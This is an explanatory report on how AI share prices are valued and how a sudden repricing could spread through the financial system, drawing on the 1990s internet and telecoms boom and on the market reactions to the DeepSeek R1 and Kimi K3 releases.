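# Market and financial-system risks from transformative AI: sudden repricing, booms and busts

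## What AI share prices assume, and how a fall in prices spreads

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence with a large and lasting effect on living standards, either through much faster economic growth or through catastrophe. Nobody knows whether it will arrive, when, or which companies would profit from it. Investors must still price those possibilities every trading day, and the price moves when their beliefs, interest rates or financing conditions change. A fast move of this kind, called a repricing, makes an asset's owners richer or poorer. If they borrowed to buy the asset, a fall in its price can also affect their lenders, other markets and people who own no AI shares.

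In 2022 AI companies, from chip makers such as Nvidia to internet companies such as Alphabet, made up around a quarter of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. By June 2026 they made up around half, according to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The index makes up around half the value of all listed shares in the world. Two developers of AI models also raised money from private investors in 2026, OpenAI in March at a valuation of $852 billion and Anthropic in May at $965 billion.

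### Price as the value of future payments

A share entitles its owner to part of whatever the company pays out in future. Money next year is worth less than money today, so investors scale down each future payment by a discount rate, the yearly return they require. At a rate of 10%, a payment of 110 next year is worth 100 now. The sum of all expected payments, scaled down in this way, is the share's fundamental value. If the payments grow at the same rate for ever, the sum has a simple form:

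P = D / (r − g)

Here P is the price, D is next year's payment, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. The formula adds up what an endless series of yearly payments is worth today. Next year's payment is worth D/(1 + r). The following year's payment is D(1 + g), which is worth D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² today. Each later value is the previous one multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as r is greater than g, the values shrink fast enough to give a finite total.

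If next year's payment (D) is 1, the required return (r) is 8% and expected growth (g) is 5%, the price is 1/0.03, or 33.3. If investors come to expect growth of 4%, or still expect 5% but require a return of 9%, the gap between r and g widens to four percentage points and the price drops to 25. This one-point revision removes a quarter of the value, although next year's payment is unchanged. The fall is smaller when the initial gap is wider. An increase from six points to seven, for example, lowers the price by 14%.

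Fast-growing companies tend to have narrow gaps. *All chips in!* (2025), a Bank of England staff analysis, reports that in October 2025 the median AI share in the S&P 500 cost 31 times the earnings analysts expected over the next twelve months, compared with 19 times for the index. For a company that paid out all its earnings, those ratios would correspond to gaps of about 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points.

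No company can outgrow the economy forever, so analysts usually forecast each of the first ten or so years separately and apply the constant-growth formula only to later years. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, used this method in reverse, taking the 2026 financing prices of OpenAI and Anthropic as given and solving for the revenue each company would need in ten years. He started from yearly revenue of $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic. He assumed that the cash margin, the share of revenue left after all costs, taxes and investment, rises steadily from minus 10%, and that cash flows grow by 2% a year after year ten.

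| Discount rate | Cash margin in year ten | Revenue OpenAI needs in year ten | Revenue Anthropic needs in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
| 15% | 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| 10% | 25% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| 10% | 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion |

Even the easiest of these cases requires revenue to grow for a decade at 31% a year for OpenAI and 23% for Anthropic, and the hardest requires 49% and 41%. The discount rate matters so much because, in the hardest case, about three quarters of the value comes from cash flows after year ten. Cutting the rate from 15% to 10% raises the value of those cash flows in two ways. The constant-growth formula values them at 12.5 times the first year's amount instead of 7.7 times, and a dollar due in ten years is worth 39 cents today instead of 25. When Peterson used the higher valuations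 investors were discussing by the autumn, $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, the revenue requirement nearly doubled.

### A sharp fall needs no bubble

A bubble is a period in which prices are well above fundamental value. A crash does not prove that there was a bubble, because a price can be reasonable both before and after a steep fall.

Suppose a company will be worth 1,000 if its technology succeeds and 50 if it does not, and investors put the chance of success at 20%. Ignoring discounting and any reward for risk, the company is worth 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 50 = 240. If a product then disappoints and investors lower their estimate to 15%, the company is worth 0.15 × 1,000 + 0.85 × 50 = 192.5. A drop of five percentage points in the chance of success has reduced the company's value by about 20%, roughly the size of fall that traders call a bear market. If good news had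 instead raised the estimate to 25%, the value would have risen to 287.5.

In *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026) argue that a valuation built on a single growth rate combines many separate probabilities, such as the chances that a new model works, that regulators approve it, and that the company can reorganise around it. Two analysts who reach different values then cannot tell where they disagree. For the same reason, an outsider who sees AI shares fall by a fifth often cannot tell which belief changed.

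The Bank of England staff analysis lists several developments that could change the expectations behind AI share prices: slow progress in AI capabilities, slow adoption by users, trouble charging for the product, shortages of power or chips, and a technical breakthrough that reduces the need for computing power. It adds that prices could also turn out to be too low if AI becomes as capable as some of its developers predict.

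### Why transformative AI is hard to price

Analysts normally estimate a company's growth from its own past and the record of similar companies. Kurz and colleagues point out that when a company rebuilds its business around AI, its past becomes a weaker guide to its future, because decisions it has not yet made will change its cash flows. The record for AI as a whole is even thinner, since there have been too few earlier booms to estimate a probability well. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, compare AI with railways, electricity and the internet, and call the analogy useful but dangerous because AI has a different supply chain and makes money differently.

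It is also unclear who would keep the profits. A technology can be enormously productive and leave little for the shareholders of the company that developed it, so investors who are right about the technology can still lose money. Competition may pass the gains to customers through lower prices, and firms that own something the developer needs, such as factories or a sales network, may take some of them. In 2025, Peterson reports, 47% of Anthropic's revenue passed through the online marketplaces of cloud companies, which took about 16% of those sales in fees. Income may also grow more slowly than use. On the platform of Vercel, a cloud company, the volume of text handled by OpenAI's models nearly doubled between June and July 2026, while the value of that usage at published prices grew by only about 15%.

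In November 2026, well-informed people disagreed by a decade or more about when transformative AI would arrive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, partly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

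Two weeks later Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He saw around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid loop in which AI improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thought this more likely than not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reported that Christiano, another researcher, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three.

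These forecasts concern somewhat different events, so they are not directly comparable, but differences of this size have a large effect on share prices. At a discount rate of 10%, a profit of 100 that arrives at the end of 2030 is worth 68 at the end of 2026, while the same profit at the end of 2040 is worth 26. Prices can therefore fall just because profits are expected later. At the same rate, a two-year delay to all of a company's profits reduces its value by 17%. Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, named late profits as one of the risks of AI investment, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

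Early arrival could also hurt shareholders by raising interest rates. Heavy investment in AI increases the demand for capital, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) judged that this may already be adding to upward pressure on real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation). If faster growth raised r along with g, the higher r would push share prices down while the higher g pushed them up.

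### Why a bubble test is also a test of the assumed value

To find a bubble, an analyst has to subtract fundamental value from the price. Nobody can observe fundamental value, so the analyst must estimate it with a model. If the price differs from the model's estimate, either the market or the model may be wrong. The economist Eugene Fama described this difficulty, known as the joint-hypothesis problem, in a 1970 article on efficient markets, meaning markets whose prices reflect all available information. Cochrane and Moskowitz rank this problem at least as important as the article's definition of efficiency. Fama told Walker in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?* that nobody can judge whether prices are right without first taking "a stance on what the price should be".

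Institutional Investor's *The great divide over market efficiency* describes the classic case. A researcher assumes that markets are efficient and that a share's expected return depends only on how strongly it moves with the overall market. The data contradict the two assumptions taken together, so at least one is false, but the researcher cannot tell from the test which one.

The same is true of the AI company priced at 240, which will be worth 1,000 if it succeeds and 50 if it fails. An analyst who puts the chance of success at 10% values it at 145 and sees a bubble. One who says 20% sees a fair price, and one who says 30% values it at 335 and sees a bargain. The outcome will not settle their disagreement, because all three probabilities allow for both success and failure. This is why Fama distrusts claims made after a crash that the earlier prices were a bubble. In a 2010 interview quoted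 by Econlib, he said that most bubbles are "twenty-twenty hindsight".

Anyone who denies that there is a bubble also relies on an assumed fundamental value. Some assumptions are still better than others, because an analyst can at least check whether they fit together. Peterson did this by supposing that the whole world spends $2 trillion on AI software and services in 2036. With a discount rate of 15% and a margin of 25%, OpenAI and Anthropic would together need 139.5% of that spending to justify their prices, which is impossible. With a rate of 10% and a margin of 40%, they would need 36.6%, or 14.7% if world spending reached $5 trillion, which would be ambitious but possible. Much of the dispute is about which assumptions are more plausible.

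Wang and Chen acknowledge that they cannot avoid the joint-hypothesis problem. They recommend calling a group of shares a bubble only when several kinds of evidence agree, including a persistent gap between price and estimated value, weak sales, and statistical tests for explosive price growth. Such tests do not by themselves prove that investors are irrational.

### From a fall in prices to a crisis

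A fall in share prices does not by itself cause a financial crisis. In July 2026 the Bank of England judged that a shock to shares alone was unlikely to pose a direct risk to British financial stability. The risk depends largely on who owns the shares and how much of the purchase they funded with borrowed money.

Suppose a fund has assets of 100 and debt of 80. Its own money is 20, so its leverage, measured as assets divided by own money, is 5. If prices fall by 10%, its assets are worth 90 but it still owes 80. Its own money has halved to 10, and its leverage has risen to 9. To return to 5, it can hold assets of only 50, so it must sell 40, more than two fifths of its remaining assets, and use the proceeds to repay half of its debt.

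A fund that has borrowed may be forced to sell. When the assets that lenders hold as security lose value, the lenders demand more cash, usually at once, in what is known as a margin call. Archegos Capital Management, an investment firm, collapsed in March 2021 after it failed to meet margin calls on bets on several technology companies. It had made the bets through total return swaps, contracts in which a bank passes on the gains and losses of a share that the client does not own, and its failure left the banks exposed. The Bank of England staff analysis cites the case as evidence that leverage can stay hidden until prices fall. Some leverage is visible, including that of hedge funds, which are lightly regulated and often borrow heavily. By July 2026 their balances with the banks that finance their share trading had risen by around 40% in a year to a record, and they had concentrated their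 positions in sectors such as semiconductors.

One fund can sell 40 without moving the market, but if many funds hold the same shares and sell together, they drive the price down and force one another to sell again. This is called a fire sale. If the remaining 50 in the example loses another 2%, the fund's own money drops to 9 and it has to sell 4 more. Levered exchange-traded funds also have to sell when prices fall, because they promise investors a multiple of each day's market return. A fund that offers double the return and holds 200 of shares on 100 of investors' money must sell 20 after a fall of 10%. In July 2026, such funds in the United States held about $200 billion, compared with about $15 trillion in ordinary share funds. They were still small but had grown quickly in AI shares.

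Losses on AI shares can spread to unrelated markets when investors are forced to sell other assets. A hedge fund with losses on chip shares, for example, may sell government bonds to raise cash. Autumn 2026 provided a partial test, as AI shares fell while government bonds were under strain from other causes. In late November, the Bank of England found that leverage and similar weaknesses had amplified some moves within markets, but that spillovers between markets had stayed limited.

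Funds without debt can also be forced to sell if their investors can withdraw money faster than the funds can sell their assets. Each investor then has a reason to leave early, because those who stay are left with the assets that are hardest to sell. In the first half of 2026, investors asked to withdraw large sums from several funds that sold private credit (loans made by investment funds instead of banks) to small investors, and some of the funds restricted withdrawals. Such restrictions prevent a fire sale, but investors who cannot withdraw from one fund may sell something else.

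Lenders lose money once a borrower's own money is gone. In the example, a fall of 25% would leave the fund with assets of 75 and debt of 80, so its lender would lose 5. Banks can take such losses directly on loans to AI companies, or indirectly on loans to the funds that finance them. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) described euro-area banks as not materially exposed to a correction in AI assets, but warned that losses could reach them through their strong links with other financial firms. A bank that takes losses may lend less to all kinds of borrowers.

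Finally, a fall in share prices can hurt the wider economy even without debt. Households whose shares have lost value feel poorer and may spend less, and companies that can no longer raise money on good terms cut their investment. AI investment contributed disproportionately to American growth in the first half of 2025, so a cut would lower incomes far outside the technology sector. Lower incomes would in turn reduce the spending that AI companies are counting on for revenue.

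## The internet and telecoms boom of 1995 to 2002

In the second half of the 1990s, American investors bid up the shares of internet companies, while telecoms companies borrowed heavily to build the networks that internet traffic would need. Both booms turned to bust in 2000. Many people lost money even though the internet went on to change most of the economy.

### Share prices, cables and debt

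The Nasdaq, the American exchange that lists many young technology companies, roughly quadrupled in value between 1996 and March 2000. By October 2002 it had fallen by about three quarters, back to its 1996 level (Pástor and Veronesi 2009, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*). Shares on the older New York exchanges rose and fell much less.

*DotCom Mania* (Ofek and Richardson, 2003) followed 400 internet companies, whose shares returned more than 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000. At that point they made up 6% of the value of all listed American companies and 20% of trading. The gains had vanished by the end of 2000. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) found that the boom and crash occurred mainly among the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales.

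Brunnermeier and Nagel cite Ofek and Richardson's estimate that internet companies' earnings would have had to grow by about 3,000% in ten years, or 41% a year, to justify their peak prices. They would have needed that growth even if every company already had the profit margins of an established business and investors required no return for a decade. The required revenue growth in Peterson's calculations for OpenAI and Anthropic is similar, but those calculations include a return to investors of at least 10% and cover two companies instead of several hundred.

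The telecoms boom had both legal and technical origins. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 increased competition for local telephone services just as fibre-optic cable, digital mobile networks and dial-up internet access were advancing. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They argue that these changes made forecasts of the market highly uncertain and, in the end, highly inaccurate. American investment in communications equipment more than doubled in four years. Companies often built along the same routes. Gerena, writing for the Richmond Fed, quotes a consultant who found trenches on every major street in Washington, D.C., because each company was laying fibre beside cable that another had laid a month earlier. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium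 on digging.

Many new carriers borrowed against business plans, before they had customers. Telecoms companies' share of new American high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default, rose from about 15% in 1997 towards half in 2000. A company that has issued bonds owes interest while it waits for demand, so late demand can bankrupt it. Noam (2006) put the industry's worldwide debt at more than $1 trillion and the fall in the value of its shares at $4 trillion. Network companies cut their investment by half, and the manufacturers that supplied them collapsed.

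Iridium, a satellite telephone company backed by Motorola, had invested around $6 billion by the time its satellites entered service in November 1998. It filed for bankruptcy nine months later, and private investors eventually bought it for $25 million, less than half a cent per dollar invested. McLeodUSA, once worth more than $5 billion, was in bankruptcy proceedings in 2002 and again in 2005, according to the research firm Caslon. In July 2002 WorldCom, a long-distance carrier that had hidden billions of dollars of costs, filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

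According to *Seeing Double* (O'Trakoun, 2025), a Richmond Fed comparison of the telecoms and AI booms, demand eventually caught up with the networks, so the investment was not wasted. The delay still mattered to investors, because revenue that arrives five years late loses 38% of its present value at a 10% discount rate. Someone who bought a bankrupt network for a fraction of its construction cost could profit from traffic that would never have repaid the builder.

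O'Trakoun found that AI investment had grown at a pace similar to that of the early telecoms boom. In the ten quarters from early 1995, American investment in communications equipment rose by 37% after inflation. In the ten quarters from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, investment in information-processing equipment and software rose by 23%, from a much larger base. That category also covers ordinary business computing, so the figure may understate the growth in AI investment. The two booms differed more in construction. Spending on communications buildings and lines rose by only 8% in the ten quarters from early 1995 and did not surge until 1999, while spending on data centres almost tripled by mid-2025.

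Britain had a comparable boom in railways in the 1840s. Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, and by 1850 they had lost about two thirds of their peak value. Parliament passed 272 railway acts in 1846 alone, but companies never built around a third of the lines it authorised. Buyers usually paid a small deposit for a share and owed the rest in instalments, which the company demanded as construction went on. This was like buying with borrowed money, and when the market fell, buyers who had hoped to sell before the next instalment had to find the cash to pay it. Much of the network remained in use, as the fibre did later. *The AI spending boom doesn't (entirely) deserve comparisons to past frenzies* (Hoffman, 2025) describes railways and fibre as useful projects that ended badly for the people who funded them.

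### How uncertainty can raise a share's value

Economists still dispute whether the peak prices were a bubble. Pástor and Veronesi (2006) answered "not necessarily" in *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?*, arguing that greater uncertainty about a company's future profitability raises its fundamental value.

The formula P = D/(r − g) shows why. As before, a payment of 1, a required return of 8% and certain growth of 5% give a price of 33.3. If investors instead consider growth of 3%, 5% and 7% equally likely, expected growth is still 5%, but the share would be worth 20, 33.3 or 100, which averages 51.1. Uncertainty raises the price by about half because growth of 7% would add more to the share's value than growth of 3% would subtract.

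If investors then learn that growth will be 5%, which is what they expected on average, the price drops by 35%. It also drops if growth is 3%, and nearly doubles if growth is 7%. The buyer therefore loses in two cases out of three, even though 51.1 was a fair price.

Pástor and Veronesi worked backwards from the prices of March 2000 to calculate how uncertain investors must have been about Nasdaq companies' profitability. They judged the result plausible because the same uncertainty would also explain why prices were so volatile. This evidence is indirect, since speculation can make prices volatile too. They attributed the crash to an unprecedented fall in Nasdaq companies' profitability in 2000 and 2001, an explanation that Gutierrez and Ready (2026) quote in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*.

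In a more recent model by the economist Dan Cao, the main factor is delay. According to the newsletter article *How the AI Boom is like the Internet Boom*, valuations in the model peaked when the internet's wider economic benefits were slow to arrive, and investors did not need to conclude that the internet was worthless.

### How success could push prices down

In their 2009 article, Pástor and Veronesi proposed a different mechanism, in which prices fall because a technology is succeeding. Their model has a large old sector and a new sector of a few small companies that use an invention such as the internet. Nobody knows how much the invention would raise productivity if everyone used it, and it might even lower productivity.

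Converting the whole economy at once would be a gamble with no expected gain, so people first try the invention on a small scale. If it fails at this stage, the small companies suffer but hardly anyone's total wealth changes. Investors who own many other shares therefore demand little extra return for bearing the risk. The uncertainty then raises share prices, as in the 2006 model.

Each good result raises the new companies' expected profits, which pushes their shares up. It also makes the rest of the economy more likely to adopt the invention, after which everybody's wealth will depend on how well it works. Investors cannot diversify away a risk to the whole economy, so they demand a higher return (a higher discount rate) on all shares, and most of all on those of the new companies. Early on, the higher expected profits outweigh the higher discount rate, but close to adoption the discount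 rate has the larger effect and prices fall, even though the news about the technology is still good.

In the example above, good results might raise expected growth from 5% to 6%, which lifts the price from 33.3 to 50. If expected growth then rises to 6.5% but the required return rises from 8% to 10%, the price falls to 28.6.

The model also gives the size of the discount-rate effect. Take two economies with almost identical beliefs about the invention, one just convinced enough to adopt it and the other just short of that point. The prices of their new companies differ by

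ln(price without adoption) − ln(price with adoption) = γA²σ²

Here γ measures how strongly investors dislike risk, σ is the remaining uncertainty about the yearly productivity gain, and A is roughly the number of years over which the gain builds up. In the article's baseline case, γ is 4, A is about 18 and σ is about 3.5 percentage points. The right-hand side is then about 1.6, so the shares cost a fifth as much with adoption as without it.

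Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of this economy. The invention was widely adopted in only about 2% of them. In those histories, the new companies' prices, relative to the book value of their assets, on average rose and then fell for five years. But across all 50,000 histories, investors on average earned the return they had expected.

An investor cannot use the model to decide when to sell, because the investors in it never expect prices to fall. The rise and fall become visible only afterwards, when a researcher picks out the few technologies that succeeded. The model does predict in advance how shares should behave if an invention is heading for wide adoption. Shares in the companies that use it should swing more than other shares, become more volatile and respond more strongly to the rest of the market. The swings should be larger when uncertainty is high and adoption is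 fast. Prices should reach their lowest point when adoption becomes certain, and productivity should start to improve at about the same time.

The internet years fit this description. A 1% move in the older exchanges went with a Nasdaq move of about 1% in 1997 and about 2% by mid-2002. The Nasdaq's annual volatility rose from 11% in 1995 to 47% in early 2002. American productivity growth accelerated after 2002. Pástor and Veronesi also examined American railroads before the Civil War. Share prices fell before and during 1857, soon after the railroads began expanding west of the Mississippi, and railroad shares fell more than others.

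The model's fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody observed when adoption of the internet became certain. Pástor and Veronesi infer that this happened by 2002, partly from the same prices and volatility the model is meant to explain. They acknowledge that they are testing the model and the date together, another case of the joint-hypothesis problem.

Gutierrez and Ready found a more serious problem when they reran the model with its original code. In the main version, people decide whether to adopt the technology only once, on a preset date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, so most of the rise in the discount rate comes at once and prices collapse. If people can adopt whenever they choose, each piece of news shifts the expected adoption date only slightly. The discount rate then rises gradually,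 higher profits outweigh that rise throughout, and share prices never fall in the baseline case.

Pástor and Veronesi had reported that the two versions behave alike, but for the version with a flexible date they showed only the ratio of price to book value. That ratio can fall while the price rises, if book value grows faster. Gutierrez and Ready tried sixteen other combinations of assumptions, and prices did not fall in any of them when the date was flexible. They could produce a fall only with assumptions they consider implausible.

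What happened in 2000 also contradicts the 2009 mechanism, which requires prices to fall while profits are still improving. Gutierrez and Ready show that forecast and actual profitability at the most highly priced Nasdaq companies fell along with their share prices. The 2006 explanation still fits, since it requires only uncertainty followed by disappointing profits. For AI companies, profitability and share prices rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. Gutierrez and Ready conclude that if an AI bubble bursts, higher discount rates caused by wide adoption are unlikely to be the reason, though they concede that nobody can measure the probability of adoption precisely.

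### Limits on betting against internet shares

Other economists think internet shares were overpriced, and they have to explain why better-informed investors did not correct the prices. An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it and hoping to buy it back later for less. Suppose half the investors value a share at 150 and the other half at 50. If both sides can trade freely, the price may settle near 100. If the pessimists cannot sell short, they can only stay out of the market, and the optimists set a price close to 150.

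Ofek and Richardson looked for signs of this in early 2000.

| Measure | Internet shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold short, as a percentage of all shares (mean) | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Interest that share lenders paid to short sellers (mean) | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Option pairs that implied an overpriced share | 36% | 24% |
| Percentage of the company that institutions owned (median) | 25.9% | 40.2% |

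A short seller leaves the cash from the sale with the share's lender, who pays interest on it, but pays less when the share is hard to borrow. The options measure compares a share with a combination of options and safe bonds that produces the same payments. If the share costs more than this copy, traders could profit without risk by selling the share short and buying the copy, so a gap that remains suggests that they cannot borrow enough shares.

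The differences are statistically significant but moderate. Almost two thirds of the option pairs for internet companies showed no gap, so difficulty in borrowing shares cannot have been the only obstacle to short selling. Ofek and Richardson add that many investors who could have sold short may have been unwilling to do so. Internet shares typically moved more than 7% a day, about twice as much as other shares.

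Their explanation does help explain the timing of the crash. When a company first sells shares to the public, its founders and early backers usually promise not to sell theirs for some months. In the six months after such a promise expired, internet shares lagged the market by as much as 33%. An unusually large number of these promises expired in the spring and second half of 2000, which allowed many less optimistic owners to sell. Investors knew the expiry dates in advance, so in an efficient market prices would have fallen earlier. They fell afterwards, which counts against the view that prices were right.

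It is less clear who the optimists were. Ofek and Richardson point to individual investors. Large trades suggest institutional buying, and new internet shares typically rose 125% on their first day of trading when such trades were rare, compared with 27% when they were common. But Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011) found that institutions bought more of the newly available technology shares than individuals did between 1997 and March 2000. When prices began to fall that month, institutions sold while individuals bought faster. Individuals may have set the most extreme prices even though institutions supplied much of the money.

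### Hedge funds that rode the boom

Brunnermeier and Nagel examined the holdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000 and found that they invested heavily in overpriced shares. In March 2000 the managers held 31% of their share portfolios in the most highly priced Nasdaq companies, which made up 21% of the market. The funds' returns show that short positions did not cancel out these holdings. Hedge funds are sophisticated and free to sell short, so they are the investors one would most expect to bet against overpriced shares.

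The managers also tended to reduce their holdings of a company before its price collapsed and to move into others that were still rising. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5% a quarter. Brunnermeier and Nagel take this as a sign that the managers knew about the bubble and profited from it. But Brunnermeier and Nagel assumed from the start that there was a bubble, so their evidence does not settle whether there was one. Managers who believed in the technology and chose companies well could have produced similar results.

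Betting against the boom was dangerous because no single fund was large enough to end it. The largest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion, while Nasdaq companies were worth more than $5 trillion in 1999. A fund that sold short had to wait until enough others did the same, and its clients could withdraw their money in the meantime. Soros Fund Management bet on a crash in the spring of 1999, and its chief investment officer later admitted that this was too early. Tiger Management, the large manager with the smallest holdings of technology shares, closed before the crash.

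An adviser who believes that prices are too high therefore needs to judge separately when they might fall and how long the client can hold out if they keep rising. A large price rise makes a crash more likely, but it cannot be used to predict the date. The most highly priced Nasdaq shares nearly doubled between the end of September 1999 and February 2000. A client who had sold $100 of them short would have lost almost $100 in those five months and faced margin calls. A client who had sold the shares and kept the cash would have missed the gains but could not have been forced out. By October 2002 the Nasdaq was back at its 1996 level, so this client only had to wait, which a fund manager cannot do if clients leave after two bad quarters.

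Many hedge funds stayed invested with a plan to sell before the crash, and in 2000 they succeeded. This strategy cannot work for everyone, because each seller needs a buyer, and in March 2000 many of the buyers were individuals.

### Why the 2008 crash did more damage to banks

The American recession of 2001 lasted eight months and did not bring a banking crisis. The fall in American house prices that began in 2006 led to the financial crisis of 2008, in which governments rescued large banks with public money. Who had borrowed, and from whom, explains the difference better than the size of the losses, since telecoms shares alone lost $4 trillion in the earlier bust.

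Someone who paid 100 in cash for internet shares and lost 75 was much poorer but owed nothing to a bank. Someone who bought a house for 100 with a mortgage of 90 owed more than the house was worth once its price fell by 25%. If that owner stopped paying, the lender could recover only 75, a loss of 15. Banks had made many such loans and also held securities backed by them, and they had borrowed most of the money themselves. A bank with assets of 100 and only 4 of its own money becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than 4% of their value. Before the crisis, some large investment banks had funded an even smaller share of their assets with their own money. They also relied on short-term loans, and when lenders refused to renew these, the banks had to sell assets into a falling market.

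The telecoms bust resembled the 2008 crisis more than the fall in internet shares did, because of the industry's debt. But much of that debt was in bonds, many of them held by insurers, pension funds and other investors that had borrowed little themselves. A 10% loss on its bonds leaves a pension fund with less money for future pensions, while a bank usually fails if it loses a tenth of its total assets.

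## Two sudden repricings after AI product news: January 2025 and February 2026

News of improved AI products has twice moved share prices sharply within days, whereas the internet boom took years to rise and fall. On 27 January 2025, investors sold shares in companies that supply AI developers, because a Chinese developer had apparently shown that a good model could be cheap. In February 2026, they sold shares in software and data companies, because new AI tools seemed able to do work those companies charge for.

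### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

DeepSeek, an AI developer affiliated with a Chinese hedge fund, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run the model on their own computers. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific problems. In a Bank of Italy study, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) argues that R1's price mattered more than its abilities. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (fragments of words), compared with $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6 million, while outside estimates for three large American models ranged from $79 million to $192 million. DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts later questioned the company's claims.

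Investors had valued chip makers on the assumption that AI developers would need ever more computing power. If a good model needed only a fraction of that power, forecasts of chip sales were too high. On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17%, from $142.62 to $118.51 (Athrappully, 2025, *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*). Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*).

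The constant-growth formula implies that a share priced like the median AI share in October 2025 would fall this much if investors cut their expected growth rate by two thirds of a percentage point.

Taboga compared these losses with those of July 2026, when another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released its Kimi K3 model.

| Share or index | DeepSeek R1 (24 to 27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15 to 17 July 2026) |
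|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese model developer) | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese model developer) | not available | −17.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |

Kimi K3 was also close to the best American models, but Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a much smaller discount than DeepSeek's. The S&P 500 fell by the same amount both times. In 2026, however, shares in rival Chinese developers fell the most, and Nvidia's fell much less. Taboga infers that investors were reacting to news about the cost of AI in January 2025 and to the arrival of one more competitor in July 2026. The comparison is only suggestive because Taboga did not adjust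 for other events. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and the July 2026 period also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

### Whether cheaper AI means fewer chips

Many people objected at the time that cheaper AI would increase total use. The economist William Stanley Jevons had made this argument about coal in 1865, when more efficient steam engines raised consumption. The outcome depends on how strongly use responds to price. Suppose the computing power needed for a task falls to a fraction c of its old level, the price falls in step, and use rises in proportion to c^(−ε), where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Total demand for computing power then changes by the factor

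c × c^(−ε) = c^(1−ε)

When a task needs less computing power, total demand for computing power rises only if the elasticity, ε, is above 1. If the task needs only a tenth as much as before and ε is 0.5, use roughly triples and total demand falls by 68%. If ε is 1.5, use rises 32-fold and total demand more than triples.

Demand for chips kept growing. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to the four leading American developers' closed models, whose weights are not public, fell from 64% to 23%, but these models' volume still grew almost fortyfold.

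Contrary to fears, chip sales did not shrink soon after R1, but these figures do not measure ε. Models also became more capable, which would have raised use at any price, and part of OpenRouter's growth came from new customers. Nvidia's revenue depends on spending by data-centre builders, who may be spending more than their own customers will end up paying.

Nvidia's shares regained about half of the loss the next day. They did not close above their 24 January price until June 2025, partly because new American tariffs made share prices fall generally in April. An investor who was right about chip demand still had to wait more than four months to break even.

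### Why the fall came a week late

American exchanges were open for four days between R1's release and the crash. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million training cost earlier, in December 2024. If prices reflect all public information, they should have moved sooner.

One explanation for the delay is that the important information was not yet public. A developer's claims about its own product are weak evidence, and Taboga notes that prices moved only after outside analyses and the first adoption figures had circulated. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. If investors were waiting for confirmation, the delay is compatible with an efficient market.

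Alternatively, specialists may have understood R1 at once, while most investors heard about it a week later. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of mainstream attention to 27 January. But the researchers chose that date partly because the market fell, so the date cannot show that attention caused the selling.

Investors may also have waited for one another. Someone who saw the threat to Nvidia on 21 January would profit from selling only once others had sold too. The app ranking and the headlines then showed every investor that the others had noticed. Hedge funds faced a similar problem in the late 1990s when they considered betting against internet shares. The evidence does not distinguish between these explanations, and all may have contributed.

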